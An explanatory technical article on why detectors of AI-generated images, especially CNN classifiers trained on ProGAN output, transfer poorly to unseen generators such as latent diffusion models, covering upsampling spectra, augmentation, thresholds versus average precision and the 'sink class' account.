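# Detecting AI-generated images and other media from unseen generators: why reconstruction-error and CNN detectors often fail to transfer

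## Generators, detectors and the problem of transfer

An AI-generated image is a picture made by a machine-learning model, called a generator. Well-known generators include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's GPT-Image. A detector is a program that takes an image and returns a score for how likely it is that a generator made it. Developers build most detectors by collecting real photographs and the output of one or more generators, then adjusting the program until it separates the two. Once in use, the detector receives images from anywhere, including from generators that did not exist when its developers collected their examples. An unseen generator is one that contributed nothing to a detector's training or tuning, and transfer means how well a detector built on some generators works on unseen ones.

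Most research has focused on two kinds of image detector. One is a neural classifier, usually a convolutional neural network (CNN), trained on images labelled "real" or "generated". The other uses a generative model to rebuild the image and measures how much the result differs from the original, a difference called reconstruction error. DIRE (Diffusion Reconstruction Error), for example, rebuilds the image with a diffusion model. Both kinds are passive, meaning they use only the finished image. Other methods rely on a watermark, which is a signal the generator's operator hides in the image at creation, or a provenance record, which is signed information about the image's origin that travels with the file.

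Detection tools are in demand because people struggle to recognise many AI-generated images by eye. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data note by Das from the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Some images are still easier to recognise. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed human data in which people recognised 84.7% of AI-generated portraits, and 80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o. Accuracy evidently depends on the subject and on who picked the images.

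### A detector from 2019 and a generator from 2021

The best-documented failure of transfer involves a classifier that at first transferred very well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained ResNet-50, a standard CNN for image recognition, on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images from a single generator, ProGAN. The pictures covered 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and sofas. The classifier also recognised images from several generators it had not been trained on, including StyleGAN2, which came out after the researchers had first written up their work.

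Latent diffusion, the technique behind Stable Diffusion, appeared in December 2021. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested the ProGAN classifier on latent diffusion images in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. It labelled 99.61% of the real photographs correctly, but only 3.05% of the generated images. It detected 62.91% of the images from CycleGAN, which was also unseen but works on the same principle as ProGAN.

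The classifier labelled almost every image real. Because half of the test images were real, its overall accuracy on latent diffusion was still 51.33%, about the same as random guessing. Nearly all its errors were generated images labelled real, so anyone who used it to check a suspicious picture would have learned almost nothing about the picture's origin.

### How generators make pixels

Generators that share a working principle form a generator family. The three families relevant here are GANs (including ProGAN and CycleGAN), diffusion models and autoregressive models. They determine a picture's content in very different ways, but each has a last step that produces the pixels. Many of the traces that detectors pick up arise in that step, at a scale too fine for most viewers to notice.

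A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, developers set the discriminator aside and use only the generator, which makes an image in a single pass. It starts from a very small grid of numbers, then repeatedly enlarges (upsamples) the grid and applies a convolution, a small filter that computes each new value from neighbouring values, until the grid reaches the size of the finished image. All eleven generators in Wang and colleagues' test set use repeated upsampling and convolution.

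Upsampling, the enlarging step, has to fill positions for which no values exist yet. Some GANs copy the nearest value or interpolate between neighbours. Others use transposed convolution, which, as *Explicit Use of Fourier Spectrum in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes, puts zeros between the known values and lets a learned filter replace them with something suitable. The zeros have an exact effect on the frequency spectrum, that is, on the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image. Take one row of $N$ values, $a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}$, and insert a zero after each. The discrete Fourier transform of the longer row, which gives the strength of each wave $k$, is

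$$\hat a^{\,\mathrm{up}}_k=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\,e^{-2\pi i\,k(2j)/(2N)}=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\,e^{-2\pi i\,kj/N},\qquad k=0,\dots,2N-1.$$

The sum on the right repeats every $N$ steps of $k$, so the spectrum of the longer row contains the original spectrum twice. The extra copy appears as a fine, regular oscillation unrelated to the picture.

The filter that follows should remove this copy, but Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) point out in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that a learned filter is not guaranteed to do so, and that many images retain a checkerboard pattern. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) found that transposed convolution added large amounts of high-frequency noise, while interpolation left too little high-frequency content. The usual 3-by-3 filters were too small to correct either problem.

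A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a real image to give a noisy version $x_t$, where $t$ is the number of noising steps, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to estimate the noise from the noisy picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

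$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

the average squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and takes away a little at a time, over anything from 25 to 1,000 steps. In this original form, every step works on the full grid of pixels, and the picture is whatever the last denoising step leaves.

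Denoising images at full size is slow. Rombach and colleagues estimated that one such model takes about five days to generate 50,000 images on a high-end graphics processor. They proposed the latent diffusion model, which denoises a compressed code instead of pixels. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. If the encoder reduces each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. The diffusion model then learns to denoise these grids, using the same objective as before but with the noisy code $z_t$ in place of $x_t$. After the last denoising step, the decoder turns the clean grid into pixels in a single pass.

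Because the autoencoder is trained separately, developers can reuse it in many generators. According to *DNA* (2026), mainstream latent generators use a pretrained autoencoder that stays frozen while the rest of the generator is trained, either by diffusion or by the related method of flow matching.

Like a language model, an autoregressive image model produces its output as a sequence, computing each element from the ones before it. The elements can be pixels, but generating pixels one by one is so slow that it limits such models to low resolutions. Rombach and colleagues describe how earlier researchers turned to compressed codes to overcome this limit. An encoder describes the image as a grid of entries from a fixed list, the model predicts the entries one after another, and a decoder converts the complete grid into pixels. OpenAI's first DALL-E worked this way.

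A latent diffusion model and an autoregressive model of this sort both end in a decoder that enlarges a small grid into a large picture, much as a GAN does. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, states that most images from today's generators come out of such a decoder, and found that the trace it leaves is highly specific to that decoder. The test passed images through an autoencoder once more and measured how little they changed. With the exact decoder that had produced the images, it caught 94–100% of the output of four Stable Diffusion versions, at a setting meant to flag 5% of real photographs by mistake. With near-identical versions of the same decoders, it caught 7–42%. A detector of this type can therefore fail to transfer even between generators that share most of their design.

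### What happens when the image becomes a file

Whether traces this fine survive depends on the file format. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is lossy. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, with the finest patterns rounded most coarsely. A quality setting, normally up to 100, controls how much detail is lost. PNG is lossless. It stores predictable stretches of the image in less space, and opening the file recovers every pixel value exactly. A generated image saved as a PNG therefore keeps the marks of its last generation step intact, while JPEG can weaken them and adds a faint 8-pixel grid.

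### Scores, thresholds and average precision

A detector outputs a number, commonly between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold and treats every image that scores above it as generated. A lower threshold catches more generated images but also flags more real ones.

Classifiers usually start with a threshold of 0.5, but researchers often set it from data. Ojha and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a held-out set of ProGAN images and real photographs, since ProGAN was the only generator they allowed the detector to learn from. Pandey used only real photographs and set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 5% of them, reasoning that an operator knows what real images look like but not which generator will come next. Even 5% is high for a large website, since it would produce 50,000 false alarms per million real photographs.

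Real accuracy is the share of real images that the detector labels real, and fake accuracy is the share of generated images that it labels generated. Accuracy is the share of all images that it labels correctly. When a test set has equal numbers of real and generated images, accuracy is the mean of real accuracy and fake accuracy. In the latent diffusion test, for example, the mean of 99.61% and 3.05% is 51.33%.

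All of these figures depend on the threshold, but average precision (AP) depends only on the order in which the scores rank the images. To calculate AP, the images are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. The precision at each generated image is the share of generated images among all those from the top of the list down to and including that one. AP is the mean of these precisions, and it is also the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking gives an AP of 1, or 100 on the percentage scale that most papers use. With equal numbers of real and generated images, a random ranking gives about 50.

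An invented set of six images makes the difference plain.

| Image | Origin | Score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | generated | 0.40 | real (wrong) |
| B | generated | 0.35 | real (wrong) |
| C | generated | 0.30 | real (wrong) |
| D | real | 0.20 | real (right) |
| E | real | 0.10 | real (right) |
| F | real | 0.05 | real (right) |

All three generated images rank above all three real ones, so the precision is 1 at A, B and C, and AP is perfect. But every score is below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore labels all six images real, which gives 100% accuracy on real images, 0% on generated ones and 50% overall. A threshold of 0.25 would label all six correctly, but the operator can only know that after seeing labelled examples from the new generator. If image D scored 0.32 instead of 0.20, it would rank above C. The precision at C would then drop to 3/4 and AP would fall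 to (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92, while the accuracy at 0.5 would stay at 50%.

Something similar happened in Wang and colleagues' own tests on face-swapped video frames. One version of their classifier reached an AP of 89.0, but its accuracy was 53.5% at the threshold learned in training. The best possible threshold for those frames raised accuracy to 80.7%. Most of the errors therefore came from a badly placed threshold, and a reader who saw only the AP would have thought the detector nearly ready for use. When the researchers reset the threshold using just one real and one generated frame, accuracy reached 65.7%.

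The ProGAN classifier did worse on latent diffusion images, with an AP of 66.0. Even when Ojha and colleagues chose its threshold using the test images themselves, which no real user could do, accuracy reached only 63.15%. Changing the threshold could not have fixed this, because the classifier's scores barely separated latent diffusion images from photographs.

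## How a CNN classifier learns to recognise generated images

A CNN classifier learns for itself how to tell real training images from generated ones. It can learn to use any difference between them, including one that only a single generator produces. Researchers who wanted their classifiers to work on unseen generators therefore looked for a trace that many generators share. The traces left by upsampling were the obvious candidate, because nearly every generator of the time relied on it.

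### The trace of upsampling in the spectrum

Inserting zeros between the values of a row repeats its spectrum. For example, the row 4, 2, 0, 2 is one slow wave around an average of 2. Its Fourier transform is 8, 4, 0, 4, where the 8 comes from the average and the two 4s come from the slow wave. With a zero after each value, the row becomes 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, and the transform becomes 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 4. The second 8, at $k=4$, represents the fastest wave that eight positions can hold, which changes sign at every step and has no counterpart in the original row.

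How much of this remains depends on how the generator fills the gaps. The table gives the strength of each wave up to $k=4$ (the rest mirror these) for the row with zeros, a row that copies each value once, and a smooth version of the same wave.

| Enlarged row | k=0 | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros inserted: 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Values copied: 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 16 | 7.4 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
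| Smooth wave: 4, 3.4, 2, 0.6, 0, 0.6, 2, 3.4 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying removes the fastest wave but leaves a remnant at $k=3$ that the smooth version does not have. In an image, the repetition runs both across and down, so the remnants appear in the spectrum as bright spots at regular positions. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* shows these spots at one quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height for a face from a generator with two upsampling steps.

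### Training on simulated traces

Zhang, Karaman and Chang gave their classifier the spectrum of each image instead of its pixels. They tested it on 14 categories of image from CycleGAN, a GAN that turns one kind of picture into another, such as zebras into horses. A pixel classifier trained only on horses averaged 81.2% accuracy over the 14 categories, and the spectrum classifier averaged 92.9%.

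They also wanted to do without generated images from the target GAN, since an investigator often has no access to it. Their simulator, AutoGAN, has the same structure as CycleGAN's generator but learns to return the photograph it receives. For photographs $I_1,\dots,I_n$ its training uses

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log D(I_i)+\log\bigl(1-D(G(I_i))\bigr)+\lambda\lVert I_i-G(I_i)\rVert_1,$$

where $G(I_i)$ is the rebuilt photograph and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that an image is real. The first two terms are the usual contest between generator and discriminator. The third, with $\lambda=0.5$, penalises any difference between the photograph and its copy. Because the copy shows the same scene, a classifier that has to separate the two can use little except the marks of the generator's machinery. Trained on the spectra of real and rebuilt horses, it reached 94.0% on the CycleGAN categories without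 a single CycleGAN image in its training set. The choice of photographs mattered a great deal, however. With apples instead of horses the average was 57.9%, and the apple photographs were heavily compressed originals with little fine detail.

Transfer to other GANs depended on how they upsample. The AutoGAN spectrum classifier scored 98.7% on StarGAN, which like CycleGAN has two transposed convolutions, and 50.0% on GauGAN, which uses nearest-neighbour upsampling five times. An ordinary pixel classifier trained on CycleGAN images scored 65.1% on StarGAN and 59.4% on GauGAN. To test whether upsampling was responsible, Zhang, Karaman and Chang built a second version of CycleGAN with nearest-neighbour upsampling. A classifier trained only on the transposed-convolution version scored 54.0% on the new one, and training on both versions raised that score to 96.5%. JPEG compression also reduced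 accuracy, from 92.9% to 48.1% for the spectrum classifier trained on horse images.

A spectral trace can also disappear when generators drop the design choice that causes it. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing zero insertion in the last upsampling step largely removed the high-frequency gap between GAN images and photographs. The paper also describes a different trace in generators whose last step inserts no zeros, a slight upturn at the extreme end of the spectrum, which it attributes to nonlinear operations inside the network.

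### The ProGAN recipe

Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on ordinary pixels, without building in a theory of the trace. They used a very large training set and deliberately damaged the images in it. The generated images came in equal numbers from 20 published ProGAN models, each trained on one category of the LSUN photo collection. The photographs came from the same categories and were cropped and resized as ProGAN's developers had done, so the generated and real halves of the training set matched in subject and size.

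The network, ResNet-50, was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so its filters already responded to edges and textures. The researchers trained it on random crops of 224 by 224 pixels, flipping some left to right at random. Cropping preserves the original pixel values, which shrinking an image would mix with their neighbours. In a test on 2,000 real and StyleGAN faces from the web, accuracy was 83.6% on plain crops and 74.9% when the researchers resized the images first.

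The training program applied any blur or compression before cropping the image. In the main version of the recipe, each image had a 50% chance of Gaussian blur, with a random strength of up to 3 pixels, and a separate 50% chance of JPEG compression, at a random quality between 30 and 100. Whenever accuracy on held-out ProGAN images stopped improving, the program made its adjustments to the network ten times smaller, and training ended once the adjustments were tiny.

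For testing, the researchers assembled ForenSynths, which combines images from eleven generators with real images from each generator's training data. Six of the generators are GANs. Of the other five, CRN and IMLE turn a labelled map of a scene into a picture, SITD brightens photographs taken in the dark, SAN, a super-resolution model, enlarges photographs fourfold, and DeepFake swaps faces in video frames. The table gives AP for three of the classifiers, all trained on ProGAN alone.

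| Test images | No blur or JPEG | Each at 50% | Each at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| CRN | 93.5 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| IMLE | 90.3 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| SITD | 96.2 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| SAN | 93.6 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepFake | 98.2 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
| Mean, with ProGAN (100) | 90.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

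Changing training images in this way, usually called augmentation, helped even though the test images were neither blurred nor compressed. AP rose by 31 points on GauGAN images and 16 on BigGAN images. This is plausibly because blur and compression remove the finest patterns from much of the training set, so the classifier also has to use coarser differences, which more generators share. ProGAN evidently leaves coarser traces too, since AP on its images stayed at 100 even when the researchers blurred or compressed them.

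Blurring in training made SAN's images harder to detect, because an enlarged photograph differs from a real one only in its fine detail, which blurring teaches the classifier to ignore. Wang and colleagues found no clear explanation for the drop on DeepFake. The mean across all eleven generators hardly changed between the first column and the second, so the 50% version's gains on some generators were mostly offset by losses on others. Even the milder 10% version was less useful for labelling individual images as real or generated than its AP suggests. At the threshold from training, its accuracy was 70.2% on BigGAN and 50.5% on SAN.

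The variety of the training images also mattered, more than their number. Mean AP rose from 81.3 with 2 categories to 85.4 with 4, 87.9 with 8 and 91.4 with 16, then fell slightly to 90.8 with all 20. A classifier trained on a tenth of the data, drawn from all 20 categories, reached 87.8. That was 6.5 points higher than the 2-category classifier, which was trained on the same number of images.

### A reproduction, and a test on faces

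Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt the method from the published description and confirmed both trends, but found that some of the numbers are unstable. Three runs of the 50% version gave APs from 84.8 to 90.7 on SITD, 72.6 to 78.3 on SAN and 72.4 to 76.1 on DeepFake. In an earlier attempt, they misread the description and applied blur and JPEG together to the same half of the images, and this small change gave an AP of 93.7 on DeepFake. The steep fall on DeepFake therefore depends on details of the augmentation, and a single figure for SAN or DeepFake deserves little weight.

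Their version also showed that variety and augmentation work together. Going from 2 categories to 20 raised mean AP from 84.3 to 93.8 with augmentation, but lowered it slightly, from 90.4 to 89.7, without it.

The choice of training generator also matters. Frank and Holz trained two matching classifiers on images of cats and horses, one using ProGAN images and the other using images from the newer StyleGAN2. With blur and JPEG at 50%, the ProGAN classifier averaged 87.6 and the StyleGAN2 classifier 74.2. They suggest that ProGAN did better because it has more in common with the test generators, most of which are also older. If so, part of the 2019 success came from a lucky match between training and test generators, and developers would have to keep adding new generators to their training sets.

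Another test from the same period, on faces, gave much worse results. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) evaluated the neural detectors Xception and ForensicTransfer, as Wang and colleagues had not yet published theirs. In the scenario meant to resemble real use, they trained the detectors on faces from the generators StarGAN, ProGAN and GLOW, and tested them on faces from StyleGAN. Xception labelled 99.9% of the real photographs correctly. It detected 49.5% of the faces from a StyleGAN trained on celebrity portraits, but only 0.1% of those from a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits. The 496 people in their online survey recognised 65.3% of the FFHQ-style fakes.

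The training set probably explains the 0.1%. It contained FFHQ photographs only as real images, and all its generated faces came from models trained on celebrity portraits. A classifier could lower its training error by treating anything that resembled FFHQ as real. Another experiment in the same study supports this explanation. It changed the photographs used to train the generator but kept the generator's design. Xception trained to detect FFHQ-style StyleGAN faces found 99.9% of them, but only 0.2% of the StyleGAN faces based on celebrity portraits. Both detectors were also vulnerable to image damage because their training had not included varied examples of it. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, reduced ForensicTransfer's detection of StyleGAN faces from 99.2% to 0.1%. Xception withstood compression much better but failed under moderate blur.

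### What the trained classifier responds to

There is only weak evidence that the ProGAN classifier learned to find the spots in the spectrum. Wang and colleagues filtered out the coarse content of up to 2,000 images per generator, then averaged their spectra. They saw spots or lines for most generators, but relatively few for ProGAN, the only generator the classifier was trained on.

They also ran an experiment that, like AutoGAN, separates the traces of a generator's architecture from the content of its images. For each of 44,000 photographs, they tuned a separate copy of ProGAN's network to reproduce that photograph as closely as possible, then trained a classifier to tell the photographs from the copies. The classifier reached an AP of 100 on StarGAN and 93.1 on SAN, so generators do share low-level traces. However, its AP was only 62.0 on true ProGAN images and 49.0 on GauGAN, which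 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on ordinary ProGAN output must therefore learn something more than the traces of the network's architecture.

A CNN classifier appears to recognise generated images partly by their colour. In *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) examined the classifier that Wang and colleagues had released. Its internal layers produce about 27,000 feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern occurs in the image. The researchers traced the classifier's verdicts back through the layers to find the maps that contributed most, then switched off the top 114. Detection of StyleGAN2 images dropped to 11.3%, whereas switching off 114 random maps left it at 96.9%. Many of the important maps responded to particular colours. When the researchers converted GAN images to greyscale,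 the median probability that the classifier assigned to "generated" fell by more than 89% for every unseen GAN they tested.

Greyscale pictures are unusual in the training data, so some of that drop may come from unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a real clue. To explain the drop, the researchers hypothesise that GANs reproduce rare colours poorly. A version trained with half its images in greyscale kept its scores when colour was missing, so the network can learn other clues if colour is unreliable.

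Later detectors do not seem to need the spectral spots either. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues found in *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) that the spots, or peaks, are still present in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3, usually as patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. They erased these frequencies and ran five detectors that had worked well on the untouched images. One, published by Corvi and colleagues in 2023, lost about half its detections. The other four lost between nothing and 26% on average. By contrast, a simple program that only adds up the spectrum's strength at the expected positions caught 98.5% of DALL-E 3 images and all the Midjourney images before the erasure, but almost none afterwards.

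The peaks can therefore help identify generated images, but most trained detectors do not use them. Mandelli and colleagues suggest that this is because the detectors were trained with compressed images, in which JPEG's own 8-pixel grid makes such patterns unreliable. Their test used uncompressed images, where peaks are easiest to exploit, and did not include the ProGAN classifier.

### Turning neighbouring pixels into a feature

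One way to stop a classifier from learning colour or the look of a photo collection is to remove that information before training. *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a feature called Neighboring Pixel Relationships (NPR), which captures the effect of upsampling on adjacent pixels instead of on the spectrum of the whole image.

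A single row again shows the principle. Suppose a generator copies the coarse values $a, b, c$ into $a, a, b, b, c, c$ and then applies a filter with weights $p, q, r$. The two pixels that come from $b$ are

$$pa+(q+r)b \qquad\text{and}\qquad (p+q)b+rc .$$

The second pixel in the pair minus the first is $p(b-a)+r(c-b)$. The difference between the second pixel and the next one, which is the first that comes from $c$, is $q(c-b)$. Differences within pairs and between pairs therefore follow two different formulas, which alternate along the whole row because the filter's weights are the same everywhere. A real generator has many channels and further operations, but its last upsampling step relates neighbouring pixels in the same general way.

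To capture these ties, NPR divides the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, $w_1,\dots,w_4$, and replaces each block with

$$\{\,w_1-w_1,\; w_2-w_1,\; w_3-w_1,\; w_4-w_1\,\}.$$

Subtracting the first pixel's value from every value in a block turns 120, 121, 119 and 122 into 0, 1, −1 and 2. A much brighter block with values 200, 201, 199 and 202 gives the same result. The subtraction removes the block's overall brightness and colour and keeps only its small internal differences. A small CNN then learns from these differences instead of the original pixels. Blocks of 2 by 2 pixels suit generators that double the image size at each step. Mean accuracy on eight ForenSynths generators was 92.5% with these blocks, compared with 89.4% with 3 by 3 blocks.

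Tan and colleagues trained NPR on only four ProGAN categories (cars, cats, chairs and horses). Over 38 test sets from 28 generators, it averaged 92.2% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for Wang and colleagues' method retrained on the same categories. NPR scored between 99% and 100% on latent diffusion images, on which the original ProGAN classifier had failed almost completely. It scored lower on images that the researchers collected from Discord channels, with 77.4% for Midjourney and 80.7% for DALL-E.

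These results support the idea that a trace of upsampling found in GAN images can also appear in diffusion images, at least for generators available in 2023. They do not prove that the trace explains the whole score. JPEG compression also alters the small differences between neighbouring pixels, so if the real and generated test images had different compression histories, a detector could achieve high accuracy by picking up that difference.

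## Why images from another generator family are called real

The ProGAN classifier fails on other non-GAN generators in the same way as on latent diffusion. Ojha and colleagues tested the version Wang and colleagues trained with blur and JPEG at 50%. The table covers two GANs and three generators from other families. Guided diffusion (ADM) denoises pixels directly, and DALL-E mini is an open-source autoregressive model based on OpenAI's first DALL-E. The last column gives the accuracy at the best threshold for each test set.

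| Test images | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Overall | Overall, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.64 | 62.91 | 80.77 | 90.88 |
| GauGAN | 99.40 | 59.10 | 79.25 | 93.52 |
| Latent diffusion | 99.61 | 3.05 | 51.33 | 63.15 |
| Guided diffusion | 99.14 | 4.67 | 51.90 | 65.20 |
| DALL-E mini | 99.61 | 4.90 | 52.26 | 60.10 |

Random guessing would have caught about half of the generated images in every row. The classifier caught about six in ten from the unseen GANs and fewer than one in twenty from the other three generators.

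### The real class as a sink

Ojha and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned to recognise the marks of GAN images and labelled everything else real. They call the real class a "sink class" because it receives every image without those marks.

The way classifiers are trained makes this outcome likely. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to "generated". The training program charges a penalty, or loss, of $-\log p$ for each generated image and $-\log(1-p)$ for each real one, then adjusts the network to reduce the total. Suppose that a feature $g$ measures the GAN pattern, with a value of 1 on ProGAN images and 0 on photographs, and that a second feature $r$ measures something that photographs have in common. A simplified classifier computes

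$$p=\sigma(wg-vr+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the network learns the GAN pattern first, it may reach $w=12$, $b=-6$ and $v=0$. Then $p$ is 0.9975 for a ProGAN image and 0.0025 for a photograph, and the loss on each is only about 0.0025. The gradient of a photograph's loss with respect to $v$ is $p$ times $r$. It has fallen from $0.5r$ at the start of training, when $p$ was 0.5, to $0.0025r$. This is about 200 times smaller, so the network learns very little about what photographs share.

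A diffusion image without the GAN pattern has $g=0$ and scores 0.0025, the same as a photograph. It may have other conspicuous marks, but they don't affect the score. A diffusion image with a faint version of the pattern, say $g=0.3$, scores 0.083. The classifier still labels it real, but ranks it as more likely to be fake than the photographs.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed part of this process when they trained the neural detector Xception on manipulated faces (*Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*). The loss on fake images became very small within a few training steps, while the loss on real images was about 100 times larger. They attribute this to the training data, in which the fakes are of a few uniform kinds and the real images vary widely. After training, two directions accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's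 internal features, which left little room for other clues.

These results support the claim that a network learns the fake pattern first. They fit less well with the idea that training then has nothing left to correct, because the loss on real images was still comparatively high at that early stage.

### Evidence from internal features and other classifiers

Ojha and colleagues also plotted the features the ProGAN classifier uses to label images as real or fake. They used t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that is designed to keep close neighbours together. ProGAN images formed a tight cluster. Latent diffusion images fell into a second, looser cluster, mixed with the photographs used to train ProGAN and those used to train the diffusion model.

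The t-SNE map shows that the classifier's features place diffusion images among photographs, but not why. It could look the same if the network had learned a genuine property of photographs that diffusion images also have. Ojha and colleagues took the looseness of the second cluster as a sign that the network had found little in common among real images, but this is weak evidence because t-SNE does not reliably preserve how densely points are packed.

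A classifier trained on the spectra of CycleGAN images shows this more clearly. In Ojha and colleagues' tests, it caught every image from CycleGAN and StarGAN, whose spectra contain a similar grid. It caught only 1.3% of latent diffusion images, 0.9% of GauGAN images and 0.2% of ProGAN images, while labelling 99.6% of real images correctly. It therefore labelled most of the GAN family real too. Detection depended on whether a generator left the same trace as CycleGAN, which not all GANs did.

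The problem also occurs in models other than ResNet-50. Ojha and colleagues trained all the layers of CLIP, a much larger vision model, on the same ProGAN data, and it caught 3.91% of latent diffusion images. A classifier trained on both ProGAN and latent diffusion recognised images from those two generators but still did poorly on DALL-E mini. The sink account predicts this, since a second training generator gives the network a second pattern to find and leaves everything else in the real class. Ojha and colleagues' remedy was to keep CLIP's features frozen and train only a simple classifier on top.

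### How GAN and diffusion spectra differ

Ojha and colleagues proposed that the missing pattern was the grid that upsampling leaves in the spectrum. They removed the coarse content from 2,000 images per generator and averaged what remained. The spectra of StarGAN and CycleGAN had a clear grid, while those of guided diffusion and latent diffusion resembled the spectrum of photographs. These plots show that the generators differ, but not whether the classifier relies on that difference. Earlier experiments had found that the same classifier depended strongly on colour, and ProGAN's own spectrum has relatively few bright spots.

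Other measurements partly contradict this. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) averaged the fine residue of 1,000 images per generator. They found strong peaks for Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and GLIDE, another diffusion model, and much weaker peaks for ADM and DALL-E 2. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023), the same group linked the position of the peaks to the decoder. The peaks were at multiples of 1/4 of the sampling frequency for two latent diffusion models whose decoders enlarge the code fourfold, and at multiples of 1/8 for one with an eightfold decoder.

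Latent diffusion images therefore carry a grid, but the ProGAN classifier missed 97% of them. Either their grid was too faint or too different from ProGAN's, or the classifier depended mainly on something else.

Some grid patterns come from the training photographs instead of the decoder. The 2023 study found that ADM and a latent diffusion model reproduced JPEG's 8-pixel pattern when trained on bedroom photographs all compressed at quality 75, but not when trained on ImageNet.

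Diffusion models also differ from GANs in how much fine detail they produce overall. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on bedroom photographs. Four of the GANs produced too much detail at the highest frequencies, while all five diffusion models tended to produce too little, especially the ones that denoise pixels. The latent diffusion model also had some of the GANs' excess and a visible grid, which the researchers suggest comes from its autoencoder.

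To find where the deficit arises, they tracked ADM's spectrum through its 1,000 denoising steps. They measured the error at each frequency as

$$\tilde S_{\mathrm{err}}=\frac{\tilde S_{\mathrm{fake}}}{\tilde S_{\mathrm{real}}}-1,$$

where $\tilde S$ is the average strength of that frequency, so a negative value means too little. The spectrum came closest to that of real images about ten steps before the end, when the picture still contained visible noise. The last steps then removed too much high-frequency content along with the noise.

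Ricker and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. The last denoising steps determine the finest detail and are the hardest to learn, because so little noise remains to be estimated. The usual objective gives these steps the same weight as all the others, although an exact statistical fit would require giving them much more. Equal weighting makes the pictures look better but their fine detail less accurate.

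Pixel diffusion models produce images with too little high-frequency content. A classifier that has learned to treat an excess of it as a sign of generation might therefore score these images as more likely to be real than actual photographs, though none of these studies tested that directly.

### How much a better threshold recovers

A rival explanation is that the classifier responds to diffusion images, but too weakly to push their scores past the threshold. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. They ran the released ProGAN classifier on bedroom pictures from eight diffusion models. At a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy averaged 51.1%, but its average precision (AP) was 72.6, well above chance, so the scores evidently still contained some information that separates real from generated images. AP ranged from 60.2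 for latent diffusion to 82.9 for PNDM, a faster-sampling diffusion model.

Mean accuracy over 19 test sets rose from 64.73% to 76.26% when Ojha and colleagues used the best threshold for each set, which they call the oracle threshold. Much of the gain came from GANs, with accuracy rising from 69.24% to 93.11% on StyleGAN and from 58.98% to 82.40% on BigGAN. A badly placed threshold had caused most of the errors on those generators.

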